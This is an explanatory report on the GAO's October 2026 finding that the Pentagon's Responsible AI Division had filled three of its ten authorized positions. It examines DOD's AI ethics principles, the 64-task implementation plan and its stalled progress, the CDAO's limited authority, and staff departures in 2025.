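# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division: GAO's October 2026 finding that three of ten positions were filled

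## What the Responsible AI Division does and why GAO examined it

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. An authorized position is a job an office is approved to have, whether or not it has the money or a person to fill it.

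The Responsible AI Division is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the central AI office of the Department of Defense (DOD), which the administration also calls the Department of War. DOD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, a few weeks after GAO reported, but the relevant documents use the older name. "CDAO" can mean the office or the officer who runs it.

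GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a total of 378 DOD use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific task or setting in which the department uses or plans to use AI. CDAO officials supplied that number, and according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, they thought the true total was probably higher. One well-known case is Maven, a project from 2017 that picks out objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Others involve automatic target recognition or agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own.

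"Responsible AI" is DOD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, trustworthy, lawful and ethical. The approach is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI. According to GAO's summary, DOD reasons that people hesitate to use a system they are unsure of, so making AI more accurate and more trusted gets it into use sooner.

### From five principles to 64 tasks

The policy goes back to 2018. In that year's National Defense Strategy the department called for using AI lawfully and ethically, and Congress told it to develop ethical and legal policies for the technology, according to CDAO's *Department’s Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022). The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, then proposed five principles; its reasoning is in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The Secretary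 of Defense adopted the AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020. The Department of Defense (2021) restated them in a memorandum the following year, and in substance they are:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
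- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how to operate it, and the methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and DOD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the capability exists.
- Governable: engineers design systems to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

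The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) gave systems that scan aerial imagery for targets as an example of what the principles cover. To apply the "reliable" principle to such a system, DOD would first have to define its use, such as finding armored vehicles in daylight images of open country. Testers would then measure how well it does that, both before and after units have it in the field. If a unit starts running it at night over a city, the old test results no longer cover that use, and on a plain reading the principle calls for a new definition of the use and new tests.

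The principle sets no accuracy threshold, though, and doesn't specify who should do the testing. "Appropriate" judgment and "deliberate" steps are just as open to interpretation. The principles apply to all of DOD's AI, at any scale, in both business applications and warfighting, so someone has to turn them into a test plan for a targeting system and a different one for accounting software. Most of what DOD has built since 2020 under the heading of Responsible AI is an attempt to organize that work.

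Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, began it with a memorandum on 26 May 2021. She restated the principles, which mostly describe what an AI system and its users should be like, and set six "foundational tenets" for the organization around the system.

The first tenet, governance, covers oversight and accountability structures across DOD and within each component (a major part of DOD, such as a military service, combatant command or defense agency). The second, warfighter trust, covers training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback. Under the third, on the product and acquisition lifecycle, DOD is to develop tools and guidance for managing risk from a system's design onward. The fourth, requirements validation, means writing Responsible AI into the formal requirements for new systems. The fifth, the Responsible AI ecosystem, covers work with other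 agencies, universities, industry and allies.

The last tenet is the workforce. Hicks wanted DOD to build, train, equip and retain a workforce that understands Responsible AI. She ordered a plan for developing a group of experts in it, with a presentation due by 1 October 2021. So the department had said the whole program needed expert staff almost five years before GAO counted three people in the division.

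The memorandum also created the Responsible AI Working Council, whose members held the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent. They represented the military departments, the Joint Staff, US Special Operations Command and more than a dozen Pentagon offices, including those of the General Counsel and the Inspector General. Hicks gave the council 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan for putting the tenets into practice. She signed the plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline.

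The Pathway breaks the tenets down into 64 tasks, which DOD calls lines of effort, and one or more DOD offices are responsible for each. According to GAO, many of the tasks are meant to produce the tools, processes and resources that people need to apply the principles at every stage of a system's life. CDAO describes one product, the Responsible AI Toolkit, as the cornerstone of the Pathway. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished, according to EconoTimes.

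### Who sets the guidance and who carries it out

CDAO officials described the arrangement to GAO as "federated". CDAO provides guidance and policy, and the components do the work. Under the Pathway, a component takes on specific lines of effort and has to find the people, expertise and resources for them itself. The officials said one of the first tasks completed was for components to designate or hire their own Responsible AI leads.

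The staffing figure does not include the leads, who work for their components and have Responsible AI as part of their job. The three people in the division were the central staff that the leads could turn to for common guidance and tools.

In 2022, CDAO took over the central role in Responsible AI from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had coordinated the work under Hicks's memorandum. CDAO's chief of Responsible AI, Diane Staheli, arrived from MIT a few weeks before June 2022, when the department was about to adopt the Pathway, according to CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022).

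The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), a directive from November of that year, is the office's charter and the fullest statement of its duties. It gives the officer "primary policy oversight responsibility" for DOD's development and deployment of AI. The officer also develops methods for testing AI and leads the department's strategy, guidance and policy on AI assurance (the work of establishing that a system does what it should), which includes applying the AI Ethical Principles. But the first duty listed in the charter is to accelerate the adoption of data, analytics and AI, so the same office is responsible for writing the safety guidance for military AI and for expanding its use.

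Three offices inside CDAO have significant roles in Responsible AI. GAO relies on CDAO officials for its description of what each office does.

Officials said the Responsible AI Division's job was to accelerate AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring. It was also supposed to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. These goals fit together if DOD is right that commanders will not use systems they do not trust, which seems reasonable for a system that identifies targets. But the goals can also conflict, and the officials did not rank them in their description. A thorough test that turns up a fault delays the system, and a rule that one program manager sees as a barrier may exist because of an earlier failure.

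The Policy Branch plans to write new AI policy or revise existing policy, in line with executive branch guidance. It uses policy "sandboxes", interagency exercises in which officials compare an AI use case with existing DOD policy and look for policy gaps, risks, and safety or performance problems. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather and share lessons from Responsible AI tools and practices across DOD, so that policy can draw on experience.

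GAO described the division's task in the past tense and much of the two branches' work in the future tense, which may be only because the office was being reorganized. In August 2025, DOD had placed CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Before that, the officer reported directly to the Secretary under the Department of Defense charter, though GAO, citing December 2021 guidance, says the reporting line ran through the Deputy Secretary. By either account, CDAO stopped reporting directly to the department's top two officials.

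### Whether the division can block a system

Nothing in the public documents indicates that the Responsible AI Division inspects AI systems and holds back the ones that fail, and much in them suggests otherwise. Readers could easily get that impression from press accounts that call the division an oversight office. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) described it as the office DOD chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI.

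The best evidence is the CDAO's charter, which lists no power to suspend, reject or switch off a component's AI system. The powers it specifically delegates to the CDAO include setting DOD-wide policy, obtaining reports and information, and communicating directly with the heads of components. Elsewhere, the charter uses the verbs "advises", "supports" and "informs". For instance, the Chief Information Officer certifies what components plan to spend on information technology, and the CDAO informs that decision. The CDAO has "authority, direction, and control" over its own organization, but the components only "coordinate with" the CDAO.

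Two provisions complicate this. A general clause delegates to the CDAO all of the Secretary's authority from statute, executive order or interagency agreement, within the CDAO's assigned responsibilities and except where the law reserves it to the Secretary. A determined CDAO with the Secretary's backing might try to read that clause broadly enough to order a stop. The other provision gives the CDAO a role in vetting and selecting AI products for use across the department. Declining to sponsor a product gives the CDAO control only over what it offers or scales up itself, and a component could still build or buy its own.

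Both provisions also concern the CDAO, and the charter does not mention the Responsible AI Division. The CDAO may not delegate the power to set new DOD policy. The division can influence a particular system only through the CDAO or when components choose to take its advice.

The charter also makes the CDAO the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer for DOD under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on the safe use of AI, which originally defined that role. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as GAO noted in a separate review of federal AI requirements, and the Office of Management and Budget then issued new memoranda on how agencies should speed up their use and purchase of AI. The role may well have survived, because the charter also refers to "other applicable Presidential policies and guidance".

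The division can probably only advise. The charter predates the August 2025 move, but GAO still relied on it in October 2026 to describe CDAO's responsibilities, and the officials GAO interviewed described assessment, testing and monitoring without mentioning approvals. An internal memorandum could still give the division sign-off on certain projects. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, but this is a requirement on the system's design and doesn't give the division the power to deactivate it.

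Any harm from the seven vacancies would therefore have come slowly, through guidance that nobody wrote or components that could not get help. The vacancies probably did not delay weapons approvals or let any weapon proceed without one.

### How the audit came about

GAO is a legislative branch agency headed by the Comptroller General. It examines how executive agencies spend money and run their programs, and its testimony to Congress lists oversight of the federal government's use of AI as part of that work. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. An agency says whether it agrees with a recommendation, and GAO keeps the recommendation open until it confirms that the agency has acted.

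GAO's review began with a provision in Senate Report 118-188 for it to review the implementation and oversight of DOD's responsible AI guidance, among other things. The Committee on Armed Services issued the report to accompany the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), the annual bill on defense policy and spending, which Senator Reed reported from the committee on 8 July 2024. A committee report explains a bill and is not law, but GAO treats such a provision as an assignment from Congress.

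According to GAO, the Senate provision concerned guidance and how well DOD was carrying it out. In response, GAO concluded that CDAO had supported the implementation of Responsible AI since 2022 but faced challenges with collaboration and its workforce. The finding that three of the division's ten positions were filled concerns the workforce challenge.

The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news account of the report. During that time, DOD issued CDAO's charter two months in, moved the office in August 2025, and in January 2026 adopted an AI strategy that prioritized speed. GAO's staffing figure is from February 2026, eight months before publication, and its count of unfinished tasks is from April.

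GAO's 24-page report to congressional committees is a series of questions and answers. Each heading is a question, such as "Who in DOD implements Responsible AI?", with a short answer below it. Many of the answers rest on what officials told the auditors, and GAO generally notes this. For example, according to Bot Mutiny, CDAO officials told GAO that three of the ten positions were filled.

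## Personnel records: ten authorized positions, three filled

DOD authorized ten Responsible AI positions for CDAO in a 2023 resourcing memorandum. News accounts of GAO's report only outline the memorandum's contents. One position was for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny, and Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) lists systems engineering, program management and AI ethics among the skills DOD wanted. These skills fit the division's work. Systems engineers examine how a model behaves when connected to real sensors and operators, and program managers could keep track of 64 tasks spread over many offices. An ethicist could help define words like "appropriate" in terms a test team can check.

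The February 2026 count of three came from CDAO officials, and none of the news accounts describes GAO checking it against payroll or personnel files. The officials were probably right, since it is hard to miscount such a small office. They also told GAO that they did not expect to hire, which makes it less likely that they understated the count to get a bigger budget. Oliverio, EconoTimes and several other outlets repeat the figure, but they all got it from GAO, so their agreement does not independently confirm CDAO's count.

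The officials said CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured after its August 2025 move. This forecast is arguably more informative than the count, since many offices with vacancies are actively hiring and these officials did not expect to hire. The accounts give no end date for the restructuring. In May 2026, three months after the count, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) still described CDAO as in a period of transition.

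CDAO still brought in people for other work despite the restructuring. Cameron Stanley, the CDAO chief, told a House subcommittee that same month that the office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, and that this had quickly brought top engineers into its projects. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) covers targeting software, drone swarms and data centers, but not the Responsible AI Division or its vacancies.

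### What the count includes

An authorized position may not be funded, and the news accounts do not report how many of the ten had funding in February 2026. The word "resourcing" suggests that the 2023 memorandum also covered funding, but the 2025 cuts may have eliminated any funding available in 2023.

CDAO could have filled the seven empty positions only if they were funded. In that case, it either chose not to advertise them or tried to fill them and failed. Otherwise, the decision lay with whoever set the budget.

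The count also probably leaves out anyone who was not filling one of the ten positions. Contractors do not normally occupy authorized government positions, and a person on loan from another office usually still fills a position in that office. If, for example, the division had three employees, four contractors maintaining its software and an Air Force officer on loan, eight people would be working there, and officials could still truthfully report that three of ten positions were filled. It is also possible that the division had no staff beyond the three.

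Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, starting in May 2025. The order reduced its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. If the office filled all 30 remaining positions, it would have no vacancies, even though it would have less than a quarter of its former civilian positions.

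The Responsible AI Division's shortage is visible only because its ten positions remained authorized. DOD could cut the vacancy rate from 70% to zero without hiring anyone by reducing the authorization to three. The number of staff and what they can do are therefore better measures than the vacancy rate.

Other people in CDAO besides the three employees also worked on whether AI systems do what they should. A separate AI Assessment and Assurance division developed tools for testing AI and monitoring it continuously, according to CDAO's *David Jin*, a biography of the division's former head. The number of people who did similar work across the department is unknown. GAO found in December 2023 that DOD could not fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills.

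### The seven empty positions

Bureaucracy Times points out that GAO does not identify the seven vacant jobs. The ethicist's job may have been one of them, or the three remaining people may have included the ethicist but no systems engineer. Three program managers could chase overdue tasks but would struggle to advise on a test plan for a targeting system, while three engineers would have the opposite problem.

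The news accounts also don't establish whether anyone had ever held the seven vacant jobs. The division may never have grown much beyond three people after 2023, in which case a very small staff, perhaps with contractors, produced everything it published. Or it may have had close to ten people by 2024 and lost most of them in 2025.

If the first history is right, the shortage could have held back the department's Responsible AI plan for most of the plan's life. If the second is right, the shortage could explain only delays that began in 2025 or later. A headcount from 2024 would largely settle which is right, but the only published count is from February 2026.

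There is also little information about staffing after February. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a GAO representative confirmed DOD had not implemented GAO's recommendations as of 22 October 2026. One of those recommendations concerns the staffing shortage, so the division was probably still short-staffed. But the confirmation is not a new headcount, and CDAO could have hired two people or lost one in those eight months without changing GAO's answer.

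### The division's people since 2022

More is publicly known about the division's chiefs than about its staff. Diane Staheli, the first chief, had run research groups at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and was trained in software engineering and human factors, the study of how people interact with technology.

By December 2022 Staheli was planning to expand the team, according to CDAO. The team was working out which tools developers, program managers and senior leaders each needed, and she wanted a first usable set within a year. She was also planning a department-wide curriculum and an academic consortium, and she wanted to measure whether the work had any effect as well as count finished tasks. DOD authorized the ten positions the following year, apparently approving the expansion she had planned, though no source connects the two.

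Staheli had left the post by early 2024. *Dr. Matt Johnson, Acting RAI Chief, Leads Session* (Payne, 2024), a caption to an official photograph from 21 February, identifies Matthew Kuan Johnson as acting chief. Staheli went on to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Constellation Research's *Diane Staheli*, which does not date the move.

Johnson had become the permanent chief by mid-2025. He has a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge and lists AI ethics among his specialties, so the division had a leader with that background whether or not anyone held the ethicist's job. CDAO's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* (2025), an official biography, credits the division with DOD's guidance on generative AI. The team was also adapting the Responsible AI Toolkit to particular uses. Johnson represented the United States on NATO's Data and AI Review Board and co-chaired a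 working group on risk management for the federal government's Chief AI Officer Council.

The National Cryptologic Foundation's undated biography, *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, uses the name Department of War, so it dates from September 2025 or later. It still lists Johnson as chief, with expanded duties. He leads on AI assurance as well as Responsible AI, and his division runs red teaming of frontier AI for the whole department, deliberately trying to make the most advanced models fail or misbehave. The added assurance role could mean that his division had absorbed some of the separate assurance division's work, but the biography doesn't address this.

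People write speaker biographies to impress, and neither of these gives the size of the team. But the division's listed responsibilities grew between mid-2025 and the later biography, so it is hard to argue that it had few people because it had little to do. By February 2026 it had three employees. If Johnson was still in the job then, he was presumably one of them, leaving him a staff of two.

The organization chart of 13 February 2025 lists Responsible AI as a unit but gives no headcounts (CDAO, 2025). Together, these records name two chiefs and no other staff.

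### Departures from CDAO in 2025

CDAO as a whole lost many people in the year before the count. In spring 2025, current and former officials told DefenseScoop of an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff (*CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*). All of them spoke anonymously, and one called the organization "clearly in crisis". But the article also names people who had left, including the former heads of mission analytics and of acquisitions and assurance, so the claim does not rest only on anonymous sources. An unnamed defense official defended the departures as part of an effort to match staff to the organization's functions.

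Some of those who left had accepted offers under the deferred resignation program, in which the Trump administration kept paying federal employees for a period if they agreed to leave. DOD approved about 22,000 employees for the first round and ran a second in April 2025. A CDAO spokesperson did not disclose how many of the office's staff had accepted.

Eleven of the 14 employees of the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside CDAO, planned to take the offer by the end of April, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. So a CDAO unit about the size of the Responsible AI Division could lose most of its people within weeks. This is weak evidence about the division itself, because the Defense Digital Service staff blamed pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, and nothing public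 indicates that the Responsible AI staff faced similar pressure from it.

Departures continued among CDAO's leaders. DefenseScoop reported that Margie Palmieri, the office's first deputy chief, planned to leave in 2025. It also reported that, according to fiscal 2026 budget documents, the office's chief technology officer directorate "no longer exists". The CDAO chief, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 after less than a year, and Andrew Mapes was to run the office until DOD hired a successor (DefenseScoop, 2025). Two months later, officials told GAO that three of the ten positions were filled. CDAO had three permanent chiefs between 2022 and the end of 2025, and Stanley had taken over by May 2026. A new chief may want to settle the office's structure before filling jobs, which would fit the officials' forecast, but this is a guess.

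President Trump also froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025. The freeze could have kept the division from replacing people who left, but the reporting on CDAO does not connect it to any of the seven vacancies.

Everything documented about 2025 concerns CDAO, its leaders or its other units. No source identifies anyone who left the Responsible AI Division that year, by resignation offer or otherwise. Some of the seven vacancies probably date from 2025, since so many colleagues were leaving, but the number is unknown and could be zero if the positions were never filled.

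### Three people and 378 use cases

DOD's total of 378 reported AI use cases dates from the same month as the staffing count. That is 126 use cases for each of the three employees, compared with about 38 each if all ten positions had been filled.

These ratios give a sense of scale, but they are not caseloads. The division did not receive 378 files to review, because the components were responsible for applying the guidance to each system. Much of the division's work also does not grow with the number of systems. Writing a guide to testing generative AI takes about the same effort whether 40 programs use it or 400 do. A small staff would run out of time first on answering questions from those programs, which takes more work as their number increases.

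Use cases also vary widely in size. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Some of these agents look up passages of the US Code, while others give guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could matter much more. An inventory might count the whole platform as one use case, just as it would count a tool that a dozen analysts use.

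Even with all ten positions filled, the division could not have checked DOD's AI systems one by one. If each employee worked 260 days a year and did nothing but examine individual use cases, three people could give each case about two days a year, and ten could give each about seven. Seven days might be enough to read the documentation and question the developers, but not to test a target-recognition system in varied terrain and weather, let alone to keep testing it after units had it in the field. A full staff would still have had to rely on the components for most of the testing.

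### What officials said the vacancies prevented

None of the published accounts quotes GAO or a DOD official naming anything specific that the seven vacancies prevented, such as a canceled training course, an unanswered request or a delayed test. GAO recommended that DOD address the division's workforce needs, but the only reason it gives in its summary is the general one of helping DOD meet its objectives for Responsible AI.

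Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the three employees were "a very small number of folks" for a responsibility that covers the whole department. That is an informed judgment that three is too few, but her published remarks did not name any work that had gone undone.

Officials who worked on AI projects also told GAO that more access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who knew them, would help them use AI responsibly. In NPR's account, which gives the staffing figure immediately afterward, the officials describe what they needed, not why they lacked it. The staffing shortage may well have contributed, but a component can also lack expertise because its own Responsible AI lead is overworked or because nobody there thought to call CDAO.

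The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and CDAO officials blamed other priorities. EconoTimes reports that these included a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. According to Johnson's mid-2025 biography, his team was building a generative AI version of the Toolkit, and he co-chaired the federal working group on risk management. This suggests that the division, or at least its chief, was busy with the work that officials said had displaced the council.

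One would expect an understaffed team to let the council's meetings lapse, and the lapse is the best available hint that the vacancies did concrete harm. It isn't proof, because the officials blamed competing priorities rather than vacancies, and a team of ten might have made the same choice if its chief had to attend all the meetings in person. The lapse also ended about six months before the February 2026 count, and nobody has published how many people the division had while the council was not meeting.

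## Progress records: 29 of 64 planned tasks unfinished

The Pathway listed in 2022 what the department was supposed to do, so checking progress against it is a more concrete way to look for harm from the vacancies than counting staff. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO took its progress figure from CDAO's own documentation, which in April 2026 showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete. If the seven vacancies delayed the department's plans, some of that delay should appear among those 29 tasks.

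### What the tasks involve

The lines of effort differ widely in size and in how many people have to cooperate. One of the smaller tasks required each component to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead, which a component could do in an afternoon by adding the role to someone's job description. Reporting took more work. The leads had reports due at six months and at one year, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). To do this properly, a lead would first have had to find out which AI systems their organization was building, buying or already using.

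The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025) lists one of CDAO's own tasks, concerning a board of advisors for the office, as unfinished at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2024. CDAO had put the task under full review because its leadership and requirements had changed. Extra staff in the Responsible AI Division would not have helped much, since CDAO's leaders first had to decide what they wanted.

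Taking an inventory of DOD's AI was a much larger job. In December 2022 CDAO was collecting data for it with GameChanger, a search tool on the department's Advana data platform, and linked the work to line of effort 1.2.4. An inventory depends on every component responding, and it starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. Even in 2026, CDAO officials thought their total was too low.

Some tasks ended in a change to an official document. Among its accomplishments for fiscal year 2024, DOD listed adding Responsible AI principles to the "DPG", presumably the Defense Planning Guidance, in which the Secretary tells components what to plan and budget for. The addition may have been only a few paragraphs long, but components take notice of anything that affects their budgets. The department also set up a Responsible AI Community of Interest that year. For the tasks on buying AI, the division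 worked with Tradewind, a DOD program for contracting with technology companies.

DOD's percentage gives every task the same weight, so naming a lead counts as much as completing the inventory. Offices also tend to do easy tasks first, so the 29 unfinished tasks, 45% of the list, could easily have been most of the work.

### How 35 finished tasks compare with the targets

DOD planned to finish the tasks over several years. Its Fiscal Year 2025 Strategic Management Plan set targets of completing 56% of the tasks by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76% by the end of 2025 and 84% by the end of 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The department's annual performance report confirms the 56% target, but the two later targets rest on Bureaucracy Times' account of the plan.

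With 29 tasks open, 35 were finished, or 54.7%. The table converts the targets into whole tasks.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Target | Tasks needed | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56% | 36 | 35 |
| 2025 | 76% | 49 | 35, unless CDAO reopened some later |
| 2026 | 84% | 54 | 35 as of April 2026 |

DOD missed the 2024 target by one task. CDAO called the target "essentially met" and named only one outstanding task, the board of advisors. That was presumably the 36th task, which would make its deadline September 2024.

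The later gaps are much larger. The April 2026 figure is about 21 percentage points below the target for 2025 and 29 points below the target for 2026. Bureaucracy Times notes that fiscal year 2026 had several months left, so the April count does not prove that DOD missed the 2026 target. But to meet it, the department would have had to finish 19 tasks in about five months. Even then, ten tasks would have remained open more than four years after Hicks signed the plan.

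DOD reported that 54.69% of the tasks, or 35 of 64, were complete at the end of fiscal year 2024. The total was still 35 in April 2026, about 18 months later.

The number of finished tasks had been rising steadily before that. DOD finished 35 tasks in the 27 months between June 2022 and September 2024, or about 1.3 a month. The 2025 target called for a slightly slower pace, another 14 tasks in 12 months, so it was reasonable, although the remaining tasks were probably harder.

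Perhaps nobody finished any tasks in those 18 months, when CDAO lost many of its leaders and moved to a different part of the department. Or some offices may have finished tasks while CDAO reopened an equal number of others, though that would be quite a coincidence.

CDAO may also have stopped updating the list. Keeping it current requires writing to dozens of offices and checking their answers, which a three-person division might well neglect. If the list was out of date, more than 35 tasks were finished by April 2026, and CDAO did not know how many. DOD responded to GAO's report with an email agreeing with the recommendations, and Bot Mutiny's account mentions no objection to the count. That is weak evidence that the count was right, because officials who had neglected the list for a year might not have noticed an error in it.

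### What the department delivered

The best-known product of this work is the Responsible AI Toolkit. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* describes it as a centralized process that identifies, tracks and improves a project's alignment with Responsible AI. According to CDAO's web page *Responsible AI*, the Toolkit puts the AI Ethical Principles into practice by helping DOD personnel find and reduce risks at every stage of a product's development.

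For example, a team building software to find armored vehicles in drone footage would write down, at the design stage, what the software is for and what could go wrong, such as mistaking a tractor for a tank. It would then decide what to do about each risk. For the tractors, it might add pictures of farm machinery to the training data and test whether the error rate fell. The team would review the list before a unit received the software, and again if the unit wanted to use it somewhere new. Much of the benefit would come from the written record, since a tester who joined two years later could see which risks the team had considered and which it had missed.

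The Toolkit appeared roughly on schedule. In December 2022, Staheli wanted a first usable set of tools within a year. DOD listed the launch of Toolkit pilots as an accomplishment for fiscal year 2024, which began in October 2023, so the pilots started between two months early and nine months late. By the time of its 2024 statement, the department was also updating the Toolkit regularly.

The federal working group on risk management, which Johnson co-chaired, was also producing a version of the Toolkit to help other agencies comply with M-24-10, a White House memorandum on how agencies should manage AI. The Trump administration issued new memoranda in 2025, so the group may have had to redo some of that work.

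CDAO's website offers a second toolkit, which covers generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). It presents both toolkits as resources for ethical AI development across the product lifecycle, so a program team's basic job is probably similar. But generative AI is harder to test. A team can measure how often its software correctly labels a tank, but a chatbot that answers questions about the law of armed conflict can give an unlimited number of answers. The team has to decide which questions to try, who is qualified to judge the answers, and what users should do when the chatbot invents a legal rule.

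CDAO officials partly blamed this toolkit for the Working Council's lapse, so the division was working on it for at least part of the time when the number of finished tasks did not change. The Pathway probably has no task for such a toolkit, because Hicks signed the plan in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If so, the division could have spent months on one of its more useful products without raising the percentage of tasks finished. That may have been the right choice, since hundreds of thousands of DOD personnel were about to get access to commercial AI models, which the plan had not anticipated.

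It is less clear how many teams use either toolkit. One of CDAO's objectives for fiscal year 2025 was to expand use of the Responsible AI Toolkit, which suggests it had not yet spread far beyond the pilots. CDAO also planned to add features and build an acquisition toolkit, presumably for people who buy AI from companies. CDAO's self-assessment guide, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, includes a question about whether an organization is using the Toolkit effectively, but a manager who consulted the Toolkit once could answer yes.

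### Whether the vacancies caused the delay

CDAO had filled three of the division's ten positions in February 2026, and 29 tasks were unfinished two months later. DOD's annual report for fiscal year 2024 contains good evidence that the vacancies did not cause the delay. CDAO said it considered that year's target achieved because all the lines of effort that the division and its partners led were complete.

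Taken literally, this means that the division had no Pathway tasks left by September 2024 and that the 29 unfinished tasks belonged to other offices, so later vacancies could not have delayed the division's own tasks.

CDAO may have meant something weaker. It missed the target by one task and named one outstanding task, which would fit a list of 36 tasks due by that September. The division may still have had other tasks due in 2025 or 2026. CDAO was also assessing its own work and had an obvious interest in describing a near miss as a success. But on either interpretation, the division was keeping up with its assignments in 2024.

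The timing also gives some reason to doubt that the vacancies caused the stall. The count of completed tasks had already stopped rising before the federal hiring freeze of January 2025 and that spring's departures from CDAO. This is weak evidence, because the gap is only three months and offices often rush to finish work before a fiscal year ends. But the Working Council stopped meeting in late 2024, which fits the start of the stall at least as well as the staffing losses do.

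The division's 2024 headcount is unknown, which also makes it hard to tell whether the vacancies explain the lack of progress. If the division had about three people all along, DOD finished 35 tasks with that staff and afterward finished none. Something besides the number of staff must then have changed, unless the remaining tasks were too big for three people to support. If most of a larger team left in 2025, the vacancies are a much better explanation.

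CDAO also had trouble with deadlines and planning before 2025. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2025), by the DoD Office of Inspector General, found that CDAO's foundational documents were delayed and that the department's 2023 AI strategy lacked an implementation plan and performance measures. Hicks signed the Pathway about eight months late, in 2022, before DOD had authorized any of the ten positions. An organization with this history might have fallen behind on its plan even with a full staff.

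The vacancies could still have slowed down other offices. Another of CDAO's objectives for fiscal year 2025 was to strengthen reporting and accountability from the components' Responsible AI leads. That requires staff to ask each lead what has happened and follow up when the answer is vague. A component that misses a deadline and hears nothing from CDAO has little reason to hurry. A systems engineer in the division could also have helped any components that were willing to do a task but didn't know how.

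This seems the most plausible way for the vacancies to have delayed the plan, but it would be hard to detect afterward because CDAO's list would show only that the component's task was incomplete. Components also had many reasons to be late that were unrelated to the division. They had to staff their own tasks, and a service short of AI specialists would probably assign its few to a weapons program before a Responsible AI report.

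The news accounts of GAO's report give only the total number of unfinished tasks. A list of the 29, with each task's original deadline and the office responsible for it, would make it much clearer how far the vacancies of February 2026 explain the delays. The vacancies would explain very little if 20 of the tasks belonged to the military services and had been due in 2023, but they could explain a lot if a dozen belonged to the division and had been due in 2025.

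### What CDAO did not measure

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that CDAO tracked whether offices finished their tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. This limits what anyone can learn from the 35 finished and 29 unfinished tasks.

DOD's annual report has the same gap. In it, CDAO's goal is to oversee the development, acquisition, testing and integration of Responsible AI tools across the department, and to hold personnel accountable for their responsibilities under the Pathway. The only performance measure for this goal is the percentage of lines of effort completed.

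Suppose one task is to write guidance on testing image-recognition software. CDAO can mark the task complete when it publishes the guidance. This raises the percentage of tasks completed by about 1.6 points, whether or not any program reads the guidance, changes its tests or finds a fault as a result.

A better measure would be the share of AI systems in use that have a written definition of their purpose and up-to-date test results for that purpose. This is close to what the "reliable" principle requires. CDAO could also compare the number of serious faults testers find before units receive a system with the number the units find later. Counting the programs that have worked through the Toolkit would be easier, but it would not show whether their systems are safer.

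Good measures of this kind are hard to build. Serious failures may be rare, and many of the systems are classified. A program that checks carefully for faults will also report more of them, so a simple count would make the more careful program look worse. Collecting data from hundreds of use cases also takes staff. The vacancies may well have mattered here, since Staheli already wanted to measure the effects of the work in December 2022, when she expected her team to grow. But CDAO had more than three years after that, and some say over what its staff worked on.

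CDAO had no such measure of results for Responsible AI, but it did choose one for a related problem, the obstacles that stop one part of DOD from using another's data. Its target was to clear these obstacles in an average of 180 days. The reported result for fiscal year 2024 was zero days, but DOD recorded the target as missed because the tracking system had launched only at the end of the year. The measure was useless that year, but once the system had some data, it could show whether sharing was getting faster.

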